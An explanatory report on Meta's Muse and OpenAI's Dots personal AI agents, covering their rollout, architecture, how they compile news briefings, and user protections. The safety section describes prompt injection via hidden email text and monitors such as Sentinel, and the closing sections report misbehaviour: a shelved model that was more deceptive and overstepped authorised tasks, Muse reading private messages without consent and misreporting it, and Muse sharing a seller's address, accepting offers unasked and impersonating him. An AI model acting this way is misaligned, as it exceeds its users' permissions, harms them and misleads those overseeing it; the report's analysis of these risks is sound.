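# Muse and Dots, the personal AI assistants from Meta and OpenAI, and their effect on news publishers

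## What are Muse and Dots, and when did they become available?

Muse and Dots are personal AI assistants. People message them as they would a friend or colleague, and the assistants carry out tasks such as sending an email, booking a trip, buying a jumper or summarising the morning's news. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes Muse. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes Dots. Both launched first in the United States, in September 2026. Muse reached the UK on 24 November and Dots on 2 December.

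Press Gazette, a British trade paper for journalists, has argued that such assistants take value from journalism while publishers can neither see nor control what happens to their work. How much is at stake for publishers depends partly on who can get Muse and Dots and how many people use them.

### From chatbot to assistant

A chatbot replies to what someone types, then waits for the next message. An agent, in the industry's use of the word, also takes actions. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), uses email as an example. A chatbot can help word a message, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's email, work out a reply and send it on its own. An agent combines an ordinary program that executes jobs, such as opening an application, with a large language model, the type of AI that also powers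 ChatGPT. The model lets the program look up what it needs as it works, so nobody has to write out the steps in advance.

A personal AI assistant, which Meta and OpenAI prefer to call a personal agent, is an AI system that remembers its user, works in the background and acts through the user's own accounts. Its memory lets it use details that came up only once. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, describes Muse turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list and taking friends' dietary restrictions into account before sending dinner invitations. OpenAI's help page, *Getting started with your dot*, says that a dot begins with whatever ChatGPT has already stored about its user.

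The assistants can keep working in the background after the user closes the app because they don't run on the phone. Each person's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in a data centre, and each dot has a computer in the cloud. Meta says Muse contacts the user when something has changed or when it needs approval, for instance before it buys anything.

The assistant needs connected apps to act in the world. These are outside services, such as an email account or a shop, that the user lets it read or operate. A Muse user can, for example, let the assistant read email but not send it. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

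These assistants also start conversations, which chatbots ordinarily do not. A dot can text its user an update that the user did not request at that moment. This is the important feature for journalism because the assistants use it to deliver news briefings, which are short, personalised summaries that they write and send as messages. Readers do not have to visit a news site to get them.

Dots is OpenAI's product, and a dot is one user's copy of it. OpenAI allowed each user one dot at first and hopes eventually to have teams of them working together (Fried, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, 2026). Meta uses the name Muse for both the product and the individual assistant, though some users rename theirs. Nick Baughan, Meta's director of global agencies, calls his "Hastings" and has used it to find a discounted jumper and buy earrings for his wife (The Media Leader, *Will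 Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?*, 2026).

### September 2026: both products open in America

Meta launched Muse on Tuesday 8 September, for adults in the United States only. People could message it in a new iOS and Android app, on the muse.ai website or inside WhatsApp, and most would use it for free. According to Fried, the app topped the download charts in its early days. Muse launched in Canada later that month. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) gives September for both countries.

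Three weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented Dots at DevDay, the company's annual developer conference in San Francisco. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* covers the speech, in which he described Dots as "an AI helper that always has your back". OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, and the "Meet your dot" entry in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the same date.

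The release notes are also the best guide to who could get a dot in those first weeks, because press reports tended to leave some groups out. OpenAI gradually released Dots to adults on ChatGPT Pro, which costs $100, $200 or $500 a month depending on the version, and to users of Business Premium, a plan for companies. Enterprise customers got a beta version that was off by default. Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had to wait.

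Meta first offered Muse to the general public, while OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers on expensive plans and, as Fried observed at the time, mostly to developers. Altman said OpenAI started this way because Dots needs a great deal of computing power and because a limited release would help both OpenAI and its customers learn how people use it (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

### October to December: the UK and the $20 plan

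Meta launched Muse in more countries over the autumn. Ingham wrote that it had reached Mexico, Singapore and Japan by 9 November. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*, reported that it launched in the UK on 24 November, having reached Australia the week before. Before the UK launch, Meta had talked to the competition regulator about its terms and signed up many British shops, including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Argos, Currys and Ocado. Customers can connect their accounts with some of these shops so that Muse can repeat their usual grocery order. With others, Muse navigates the shop's website. Clifton (2026), in Politico's *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, called Muse the first AI agent product from a Big Tech company in the country.

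Muse launched in the UK in November 2026. Americans had been using it for eleven weeks by then, and Dots had been on sale outside the UK for eight weeks.

On 28 October, meanwhile, OpenAI began a trial that let Pro users in the US text their dot through iMessage or RCS, the messaging systems on iPhones and Android phones. By 20 November it was also testing Dots on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan, which costs $20 a month, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced Dots for Plus subscribers worldwide and for the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Plus subscribers pay nothing extra. The Free plan and the Go plan, which is cheaper than Plus, still have no dot, as Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) points out. Even Plus subscribers may not have seen one immediately,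 because OpenAI is switching accounts over gradually.

Dots became available to individual customers in the UK on 2 December. Some British companies on business plans may have had them earlier, because the September release notes exclude the UK only for Pro subscribers. However, the December announcement describes expanding availability "across plans" to the UK, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, says this was the first time dots were available there.

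The main change between September and December was that dots became cheaper to run. At launch every dot used GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's top model. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, told *Fortune* in early November that a mass release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. That month OpenAI began to route different tasks to different models, first to the lighter GPT-6.1 Terra. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI estimates that Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, based on its own test, LifeVal, which covers jobs such as booking a class or unsubscribing from email lists. The lowest price for getting a dot fell from $100 a month to $20.

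Dots arrived in mainland Europe on 2 December, and Meta announced Muse for the EU five days later in *Meet Muse* (2026). In Britain, Muse arrived before Dots.

### The two products compared

*Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse still ran on Muse Spark, a model from Meta's own AI laboratory, when it launched in Britain. The table gives the other details as of early December 2026.

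| | Muse | Dots | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free for most uses; paid plans for people who want more | No free version; comes with ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month and with dearer plans | Meta; Forlini; Thesis9 |
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 on Plus and Pro | ABC News; OpenAI |
| Countries | US, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Singapore, Australia, UK; EU from 7 December | Worldwide where OpenAI supports ChatGPT, including the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | Ingham; Hutchinson; Meta; OpenAI |
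| Where users message it | Muse app, muse.ai, WhatsApp | ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams, voice calls; text messages (in beta for US Pro users from October) | Meta; OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Model at launch | Muse Spark | GPT-6 Astra | Meta; OpenAI |
| Model now | Muse Spark (UK launch) | Several, by task, including GPT-6.1 Terra | Faisal; Forlini |
| Main uses | Shopping, travel, email, bills | Meetings, documents, research and software; increasingly household tasks | Ingham; CBS News; OpenAI |

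Muse is free to use, but Ingham reports that Meta will take a fee on transactions it helps bring about. Shopping is the most popular use, named by a quarter of North American users.

The uses of Muse and Dots are becoming more similar. On the day OpenAI unveiled Dots, Meta announced that Muse could connect to a range of tools for small businesses. OpenAI's December announcement describes many household tasks. In one example, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier is now on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. In another, a dot monitors several websites for flats within a budget.

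### How many people use them

The best-known figure for Muse is 10 million US downloads in 40 days, which TechCrunch reported on 20 October. The Media Leader, which links to that report, places the milestone in early October, but 40 days from 8 September is 18 October, so the later date must be right. The figure does not show how many of the people who installed the app went on to use it.

The number of accounts is a slightly better guide to how many people use Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, as the broadcaster CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Ingham's figure of 11 million users in the same two countries, from 9 November, appears to be the same measure a few weeks later. Account and download numbers can differ because people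 can install the app without signing up, or use Muse through WhatsApp or the web without installing anything.

Daily users are the most telling of these measures because they show how many people come back. The Media Leader reports 2.1 million daily users in early October and 5.2 million by the end of November. This increase of about two and a half times suggests that people didn't just try Muse once and drop it, though some of the growth probably came from the countries that Meta added in between. Dividing the 5.2 million by the 11 million North American accounts would not give a reliable share of owners who use Muse every day, because the two figures come from different weeks and may cover different countries.

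There is no figure yet for Muse users in the UK. The Media Leader said on 3 December, nine days after the launch, that the number was not clear. No user figure for Dots is public, in the UK or elsewhere. Its potential audience is smaller in one respect, because every user needs a paid ChatGPT plan, whereas any adult in a country where Muse is available can try it for free.

These numbers also don't measure how many people get their news from an assistant. Five million daily users is a large audience for a product three months old, but using Muse to reorder groceries doesn't affect newspapers. The share of users who ask for a news briefing could be large or tiny.

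### Rivals and the Muse Charm

Meta and OpenAI have competitors in this market. Forlini and Fried both name Instinct, a startup with a similar assistant. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview, an early version for testing. Apple has revamped Siri. Fried judged in September that Apple's AI was not really at the agent stage, but expected Siri to matter anyway because it is on every iPhone.

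In the first week of December, Meta began selling the $299 Muse Charm in the United States. The device lets people talk to their assistant without a phone or computer. Meta also plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses.

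## How do the assistants work, and how do they produce a news briefing?

Muse and Dots have much the same design. Each combines a large language model with a virtual machine, stored notes about the user, connected apps and a way to start work without a new message. An assistant uses the same general-purpose parts to prepare a morning news briefing as it does to look for a flat or chase a refund.

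### The parts of the system

The language model works out each step of a task. It receives a block of text, which might contain the user's request, some notes about the user and the contents of the last web page opened. It then produces either a message to the user or a command, such as one to open a web address. The software around the model carries out the command and passes the result back as more text. This loop repeats until the model produces a finished answer. A briefing that draws on ten articles could take dozens of rounds.

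The model therefore has to be good at both writing and operating a computer. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, a new version of its model, six days before it launched Muse. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta said the update significantly improved performance in coding and agentic tasks, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, expected the changes to help with personal agents.

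Meta calls the virtual machine Muse Secure VM. Meta says it holds the assistant, the user's data and the login details for any service the user connects, and that it has its own web browser. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes an encrypted connection between the virtual machine and Meta's apps on the user's devices. A separate program, Sentinel, checks what Muse does on the internet. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for dots. When either assistant opens a newspaper's website, the visit comes from a data centre rather than from the reader's phone.

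A language model on its own retains nothing from one session to the next, so the software around it saves notes and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things. In its Japanese launch post, OpenAI says that a dot gradually learns its user's preferences, way of thinking and expected standard of work. According to OpenAI's release notes, a dot that replies by text message has the same memory and plugins (add-ons that link it to outside services) as in the ChatGPT app.

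Email and calendars are the connected apps that matter most for news. An inbox may contain newsletters, and a calendar shows where someone is going and who they are meeting. On 27 October OpenAI added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, which let ChatGPT find emails, catch up on an inbox and check a schedule.

ChatGPT can run tasks, such as a daily briefing, on a schedule. A page lists the user's scheduled tasks and lets them pause, edit or delete each one, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. Users can choose an exact time or a part of the day, such as the morning. Tasks can also start when an event occurs or monitor for changes over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT checks dashboards each morning and sends a summary of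 what has changed. A user could get a news briefing by replacing the dashboards with news sites.

These features belong to ChatGPT and to ChatGPT Work, its mode for longer jobs. Dots is part of ChatGPT, so it probably uses the same scheduler, but the release note introducing it says only that dots are "always-on" and keep making progress between conversations.

Meta gives less detail about when Muse starts work unprompted. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces a promotional image in which Muse points out that Halloween is coming and offers to order costumes. In its launch announcement, Meta doesn't mention a daily timetable, but it promises users a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, which implies that Muse keeps a list of future tasks.

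### What testers have asked the assistants to do

As of early December 2026, no reviewer appears to have published a test that asked Muse or Dots for the news and recorded the prompt, sources and links, and the most similar test is about vacuum cleaners.

In *AI shopping assistants are cutting reviewers out of the sale*, Pachal (2026) asked Muse to pick a robot vacuum. Muse replied with only a couple of models and a link to buy each. When Pachal asked how it had chosen them and whether it had consulted review sites, Muse listed shop pages and several review roundups. The roundup it had relied on most was Vacuum Wars, a site that tests the machines by hand. Another thinly repackaged Vacuum Wars' data, and a third was an AI-generated list on an aromatherapy blog.

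Three big American reviewers that have published guides to robot vacuums were missing. They were PCMag, Consumer Reports and Wirecutter, which belongs to *The New York Times*. Pachal suspects they were missing because their owners try to keep AI companies out, and notes that Consumer Reports keeps its full ratings for members. This is a guess, because Muse never reported that a site had blocked it.

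Pachal stresses that this was one test in one app, and that Muse's account of what it read may be inaccurate. The second caveat is more serious, because a language model answers questions about its earlier work by generating new text, which can be wrong or incomplete. Muse's activity record would be better evidence if it lists every page the browser opened.

The published evidence on Dots is about office work. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a short trial by Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer. Newton's dot declined a radio interview that clashed with another appointment, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in a document for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. The insurance job is the most relevant to news because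 the dot combined private files with public web pages, which a personalised briefing also requires.

### An illustration: "send me the news at 7 each morning"

The exchange below is hypothetical. It follows the companies' descriptions where they cover a step, and is otherwise based on how such systems generally work.

Suppose a nurse in Leeds sends this request to her assistant. She supports Leeds United, has asked the assistant about NHS pay before, and has a flight to Lisbon in her calendar for Friday.

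The model first turns her sentence into a stored task, with a start time, a rule for repeating it and a written instruction to use later. Her request doesn't specify how long the briefing should be, whether she wants it at weekends or what counts as "the news". The assistant can ask her or fill the gaps itself. If she uses ChatGPT's scheduler, she can view and change the task later.

At seven the next morning, or a few minutes earlier to allow time for the work, an ordinary scheduling program starts the task, even if her phone is off. The model receives the stored instruction, the date and a selection of notes about her.

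The model then uses the notes and the calendar to choose topics, which might be the national headlines, NHS pay, Leeds City Council, the football and anything that could disrupt flights to Portugal. OpenAI advertised this kind of personal selection before Dots existed. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to look at a calendar and brief the user on client meetings "based on recent news". A newspaper editor starts with the day's events and decides which of them matter to readers, but the assistant chooses topics for this particular reader before it opens any articles. An important story that matches none of her notes will reach her only if the general headlines include it.

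The model then writes search queries, such as "nurses pay offer December 2026", and receives a list of page titles, addresses and short extracts. It then chooses which pages to open, and publishers have reason to worry about this choice. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports research showing that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini often bypass local publishers, even on local matters such as crime and the council. If a dot does the same, the nurse's item about Leeds City Council will come from the council's own website rather than from a reporter who attended the meeting. The research did not cover Muse or Dots, but Dots comes from the same company as ChatGPT, so it could easily do the same.

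The browser opens the chosen pages, and the software passes their text to the model. The model may get only a headline and two paragraphs from a paywalled article, and it gets nothing from a site that blocks automated visitors. In either case, it can try another outlet that has covered the same event, so the briefing may still cover the story even if one publisher keeps the assistant out.

The model takes perhaps fifteen pages of text, drops repeats and old stories, and ranks the rest. Pachal's vacuum test shows a weakness at this stage. Two of the "review sites" in Muse's answer relied on the same hands-on tests, because one had repackaged the other's data. The problem is larger in news. If twenty websites rewrite one agency report, a model could mistake the copies for independent confirmations, and it could summarize a copy rather than the original.

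The model now writes two or three sentences on each item in its own words, and it can introduce errors at this step. It may add links but doesn't have to. In Pachal's test, the recommendation linked to shops where the user could buy the product, and the assistant named the reviewers only when asked. With news there is nothing to buy, so the obvious page to link to is the article itself. It is not known whether Muse and Dots usually do this.

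Finally, the assistant sends the briefing through the messaging channel the user has chosen. A dot's text messages go through an outside company, Linq. If the nurse replies "less football, please", the assistant can save this as another note and use it the next day.

Suppose she had instead written "tell me if a strike affects my flight". The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's scheduled research tasks send an alert only when something has changed. An assistant that works this way could check Portuguese news sites every day until Friday and never message her. She would still have benefited from the journalism, because she could infer from the silence that her flight is probably fine.

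### Five routes from the publisher to the briefing

The nurse's assistant found its articles by searching and then opening pages. Journalism can get into a briefing in three other ways, which differ in how much the publisher knows and whether anyone has paid.

**A search index** is a searchable collection of web pages. A crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk, visits the publisher's site in advance, and the assistant later searches the collection. The assistant may not need to visit the site itself if the stored extract contains enough. The Decoder confirms that ChatGPT's scheduled research tasks search the web, so Dots very probably does too. Meta's launch announcement describes a browser but not a search index. Muse must have had some way of finding obscure pages such as the aromatherapy blog, and a search index is the most likely one, but Pachal's test does not show whether Muse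 used one.

**A live page visit** happens when the assistant's browser opens an article because a user's request requires it at that moment. The trade term for each such visit is a user-triggered fetch. Both companies confirm that their assistants can browse, and Meta says Muse can also fill out forms. The flat-hunting dot in OpenAI's December announcement watches several websites, and Newton's dot consulted city websites. OpenAI also has a help page for website owners who want ChatGPT Work's cloud browser to reach their sites reliably. None of these examples involves a news site, but a browser that can load a property listing can also load a newspaper article.

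A **licensed feed** is a set of articles that a publisher supplies to an AI company under a contract. Neither Meta's launch announcement nor the release note that introduced Dots mentions one. OpenAI has deals with some publishers, but a deal that covers ChatGPT's answers doesn't necessarily cover what a dot does in the background.

Publishers could also build a connection themselves. CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* describes three tools that the media technologists Lucky Gunasekara and Florent Daudens promoted at a journalism festival in Perugia. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for linking AI systems to other software, and a publisher could use it to control who gets its articles and in what format. Skill.md lets a publisher attach instructions, for example to attribute quotations and include citations. Really Simple Licensing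 sets out the legal terms, including which uses the publisher allows and what it wants in return. Since OpenAI's event-driven automations already use MCP, connecting a publisher's feed to a dot may take fairly little technical work.

The greater obstacle is commercial, because AI companies would have to agree to use the official connection when they can often get the same text from the open web. CJR cites Wikipedia as a discouraging example. It had offered a paid data service for years while AI companies copied its pages for free, and some of them signed agreements only after Wikipedia complained in public.

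If the user lets the assistant read email, it can read **newsletters in the user's inbox** without visiting a website. OpenAI's release notes describe automations that can prepare a summary when new information arrives in a connected app, so a newsletter arriving at 6.30 might itself start the briefing, if the mail plugin supports this. Paid newsletters are more sensitive because the email may contain the full text of an article that is behind a paywall on the web. Both companies confirm that their assistants can read email, but neither has described using it to compile the news.

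**A paid login** would let the assistant read whatever its user has subscribed to. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites with passwords saved in ChatGPT's Password Manager or in 1Password, a separate password service. Muse can already use passwords that people type into its browser, although Meta says it cannot see them, and in September Meta said that 1Password support was "coming soon". A subscriber to *The Times* could probably ask either assistant to log in and read the paper, but no tester has reported trying it.

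| Route | Muse | Dots | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Likely; Meta has not confirmed it | Confirmed for ChatGPT's scheduled research tasks, so very likely | Pachal; The Decoder |
| Live page visit | Confirmed, though not for news sites | Confirmed and observed, though not for news sites | Meta; OpenAI; *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* |
| Licensed feed | Possible | Possible | CJR |
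| Newsletters in the inbox | Email reading confirmed; use for news possible | Email reading confirmed; use for news possible | Meta; OpenAI |
| Paid login | Use of stored passwords confirmed; use for news possible | Sign-in to websites confirmed; use for news possible | Meta; Ortiz |

The reader would have trouble telling these routes apart. Two sentences about NHS pay look the same whether they came from a stored extract, a live visit, a licensed feed or a newsletter for which the nurse pays £8 a month. Even a link may not show which route the assistant used, since it could read an article in an email and link to the web version.

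### ChatGPT Pulse, the 2025 predecessor

Personalised AI briefings are older than Muse and Dots. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025, a year before Dots, as a preview for Pro subscribers on mobile phones. Pulse offered users information without waiting for a question. According to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), Pulse based its suggestions on the app's memory of past chats and presented them in an interface like the Google app's. CJR lists Pulse and another product, Huxe, as tools that generate personalised news briefings from stored calendars, emails, interests and preferences.

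So the selection method in the nurse's example, which starts from what the system knows about the reader, already existed in 2025, as did the use of feedback. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that users' reactions would shape what Pulse did and that it would learn their goals over time.

The biggest change since then is the number of tools the assistant can use. Pulse connected to email and calendar at launch, while a dot can use thousands of apps and its own computer. Simo expected each new connection to create more actions for the assistant to take. OpenAI had offered such a computer separately since July 2025 in ChatGPT agent, which could navigate websites and ask the user to log in securely when necessary. Dots combines Pulse's unprompted updates with ChatGPT agent's ability to use the web. If a dot finds a story about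 a rail strike, it can look for another train and ask its owner whether to book it, which Pulse users had to do themselves.

Pulse was part of the ChatGPT app, whereas dots can also reach people through other messaging services. Muse goes further because it was a messaging product from the start. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) compares Muse's interface to a text thread and notes that users can name their assistant, design its avatar and adjust how it communicates.

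Some people did not want a chatbot that started conversations. In 2025 Axios recalled how Microsoft's Clippy had irritated people, reported that some users found ChatGPT's persistent memory intrusive, and warned that Pulse could encourage people to share too much. These objections are stronger for an assistant that can read its user's inbox and text them at seven in the morning.

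## What protects the users of these assistants?

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an assistant with access to an inbox and a bank card may email a stranger or buy the wrong thing before the user notices. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Veronica Rivera, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech and compares using an agent to giving someone your keys and a to-do list. How much an agent can help or harm its user depends on what it can access.

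One danger is that the assistant does more than its user wanted, because people give short, vague instructions. Someone who writes "sell my keyboard" hasn't said what price is too low or who may have their address, and the assistant may decide both without asking.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes text hidden in a page or message for an instruction. Because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, the model has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. Hidden text in an email might tell the assistant to forward other emails to the attacker. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a single hidden instruction can extract data from a linked inbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*.

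Private data can also leak without an attacker. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history in less than a second. The user can withdraw access later, but the agent has already seen the data. According to UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, nothing can undo a disclosure, although recovery tools can restore a file.

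Meta's security guidance for AI agents includes the Agents Rule of Two, under which an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, accessing private data, and changing things or sending information out. An agent with all three could read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it away, so it needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Muse and Dots can both do all three. Even the nurse's morning briefing combines web pages that anyone could have written with her private calendar, and the assistant that prepares it can also send email.

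### How Meta tries to contain Muse

Meta says each user's virtual machine is "contained so no one else's agent can reach it" (quoted in Gear Live, 2026). This should stop one person's assistant from reading another person's data, but it can't stop an assistant from misusing its own user's data. Meta relies mainly on Sentinel to prevent such misuse.

Sentinel is a second agent that runs on the same machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level and says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. According to Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Sentinel checks whatever is about to leave the machine against the policies that authorise such transfers, the trade site SiliconANGLE reports. Constantin adds that Sentinel treats read and write permissions separately and that permissions expire. It lets low-risk tasks through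 and asks the user before anything consequential.

Separating Sentinel from Muse helps protect against prompt injection. A web page that manipulates Muse may not affect Sentinel, which can still block an email containing bank details to an unfamiliar address.

Meta also withholds passwords and card details from Muse. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi describes "surrogate tokens", which replace the real credentials while Muse works. A hidden instruction therefore can't make Muse reveal a password. For purchases, the payment company Stripe issues a card number that works only once, so a dishonest shop can't reuse it. These are probably Meta's strongest protections because they don't depend on a model judging a situation correctly. They don't stop Muse from buying the wrong item, so it also asks the user before it pays.

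Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch. Even occasional failures matter for a product with millions of users, because an attacker can reach many assistants by putting one piece of text on a popular page.

### How OpenAI limits Dots

OpenAI relies more on rules the user sets. It says in its safety post that users choose which apps to connect and what their dot may do on its own. They can add preferences through a feature called Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before the dot acts. One early tester's dot noticed an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it and sent it once he approved, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

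Dots has its tightest limits when it works without being asked. TechSpot reports that a dot uses read-only tools for background research it starts itself, so it can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. A hidden instruction could still mislead the research, but it couldn't make the dot send an email at that point. Any follow-up action goes through a separate check.

Under this limit, a dot that looks up a story on its own initiative can't operate the browser, so it has to use a search tool or something similar. The limit probably doesn't apply to a briefing that the user has scheduled, since the user asked for it.

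ChatGPT has a stronger defence called Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts its access to the web and outside services. As Infosecurity Magazine explains, it blocks the last step of an attack, when the data would leave. It does not try to recognise malicious text. OpenAI offered it to enterprise customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in early June. Workspace administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available when the setting is on. OpenAI designed it for ChatGPT before Dots existed, and it is unclear how it applies to a dot. Few owners would want to use it anyway, because a dot can do little without outside services.

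Users can also give a dot access to their laptop, which could expose files they never put in a connected app.

The two companies require approval for similar things:

| Action | Muse | Dots | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Asks the user first | Asks the user first | Mathrubhumi; TechSpot |
| Sending an email | Asks first, though an existing permission may cover it | Depends on the user's rules; a separate check comes first | Mathrubhumi; SiliconANGLE; OpenAI |
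| Changing a password | Cannot see stored passwords | Leaves it to the user | Constantin; TechSpot |
| Looking something up | Usually low-risk, so no approval | No approval for read-only research | Constantin; TechSpot |

### Advertising, AI training and other people's data

Meta earns most of its money from targeted advertising, so people have reason to worry about giving it access to their email. The company says that Muse contains no advertising and that it keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system", so users have to trust Meta to keep it. Meta has also promised a confidential version, due later in 2026, with a technical guarantee that the company could not see what happens in a user's workspace.

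Meta's planned transaction fee would let it profit from purchases without showing adverts, so it has a commercial interest in what Muse recommends even when conversations are kept out of its advertising systems.

OpenAI makes a similar promise for ChatGPT as a whole. *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* says the company never sells users' data and doesn't share their conversations with advertisers or marketing partners.

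Both companies let users opt out of having their data used for training. For Muse, this implies that Meta may train on users' interactions until they opt out. In ChatGPT, the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone" and is under Data Controls, according to Privacy International's *ChatGPT*. It probably also covers Dots, which is part of ChatGPT. It is less clear whether an "interaction" includes everything the assistant reads while doing a task, such as a paid newsletter in the user's inbox.

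A user can change a setting to stop a dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but Sataua reports that this doesn't automatically delete information the dot has already received. The user can ask OpenAI to delete it.

Users' friends, relatives and colleagues have fewer choices. Krištopaitytė (2026) warned on 5 October, in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, that Muse's memory may hold details about people who have never used it. Someone who emails a Muse user can't change that user's settings. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, oversees how companies handle such information.

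Journalists have particular reason to be careful, because their inboxes may identify confidential sources. *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that trains journalists in digital security, warns that agents may behave unexpectedly once they have access to a lot of personal data. A reporter who connects a work inbox exposes sources to that risk too.

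### Why Dots did not launch on OpenAI's newest model

On 28 September, the day before it unveiled Dots, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model does what people want and stays within the limits they set. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was also more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

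Dots therefore launched on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever planned to use the newer model for Dots.

Persistence is both useful and dangerous in an assistant that works for hours without supervision. If a dot needs a document from a folder the user hasn't given it access to, it should stop and ask. A more persistent model might look for another way to get the document, perhaps through a colleague's shared link or an old email attachment. A chatbot with the same tendency but no access to the user's accounts would have far fewer ways to cause trouble.

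Dots now runs on several models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which is a different model from the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This makes early reviews a weaker guide to safety, because a dot that behaved well on GPT-6 Astra in September may use a different model for the same request in December.

### What has gone wrong since September

The published reports of failures concern Muse, and no comparable case involving a dot appears to have become public by early December. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's assistant is safer, because until December Dots was mostly limited to people on expensive plans.

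Some early concern was about what Muse could work out from data users had chosen to share. On 14 September, six days after the launch, Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reported that in early testing Muse had used an Amazon delivery address to work out where a user's family was. Requiring the user's approval before Muse buys something or sends an email wouldn't prevent this, because Muse only had to read an account the user had connected.

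TechRadar reported a more serious complaint the same month. According to *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse looked through a writer's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing. If that is right, users have another reason to check Muse's activity record rather than ask Muse what it did.

Meta had also experimented internally with human contractors who handled phone calls for Muse. It ended the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns, TechSpot reports. One contractor had made a racist remark during a call.

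The best-documented case involves Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto who had listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises *The Guardian*'s account of 28 September. When a buyer called Usman asked whether the keyboard was still for sale, Muse answered from Robb's account, agreed a price and sent Robb's address. Several hours later Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and texted to say he was there. Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. Usman left after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse sent him an apology, written as if from Robb, saying he had got tied up.

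Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. He also says Muse accepted low offers without asking him. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but this proves little because a language model can produce an apology whether or not it is at fault.

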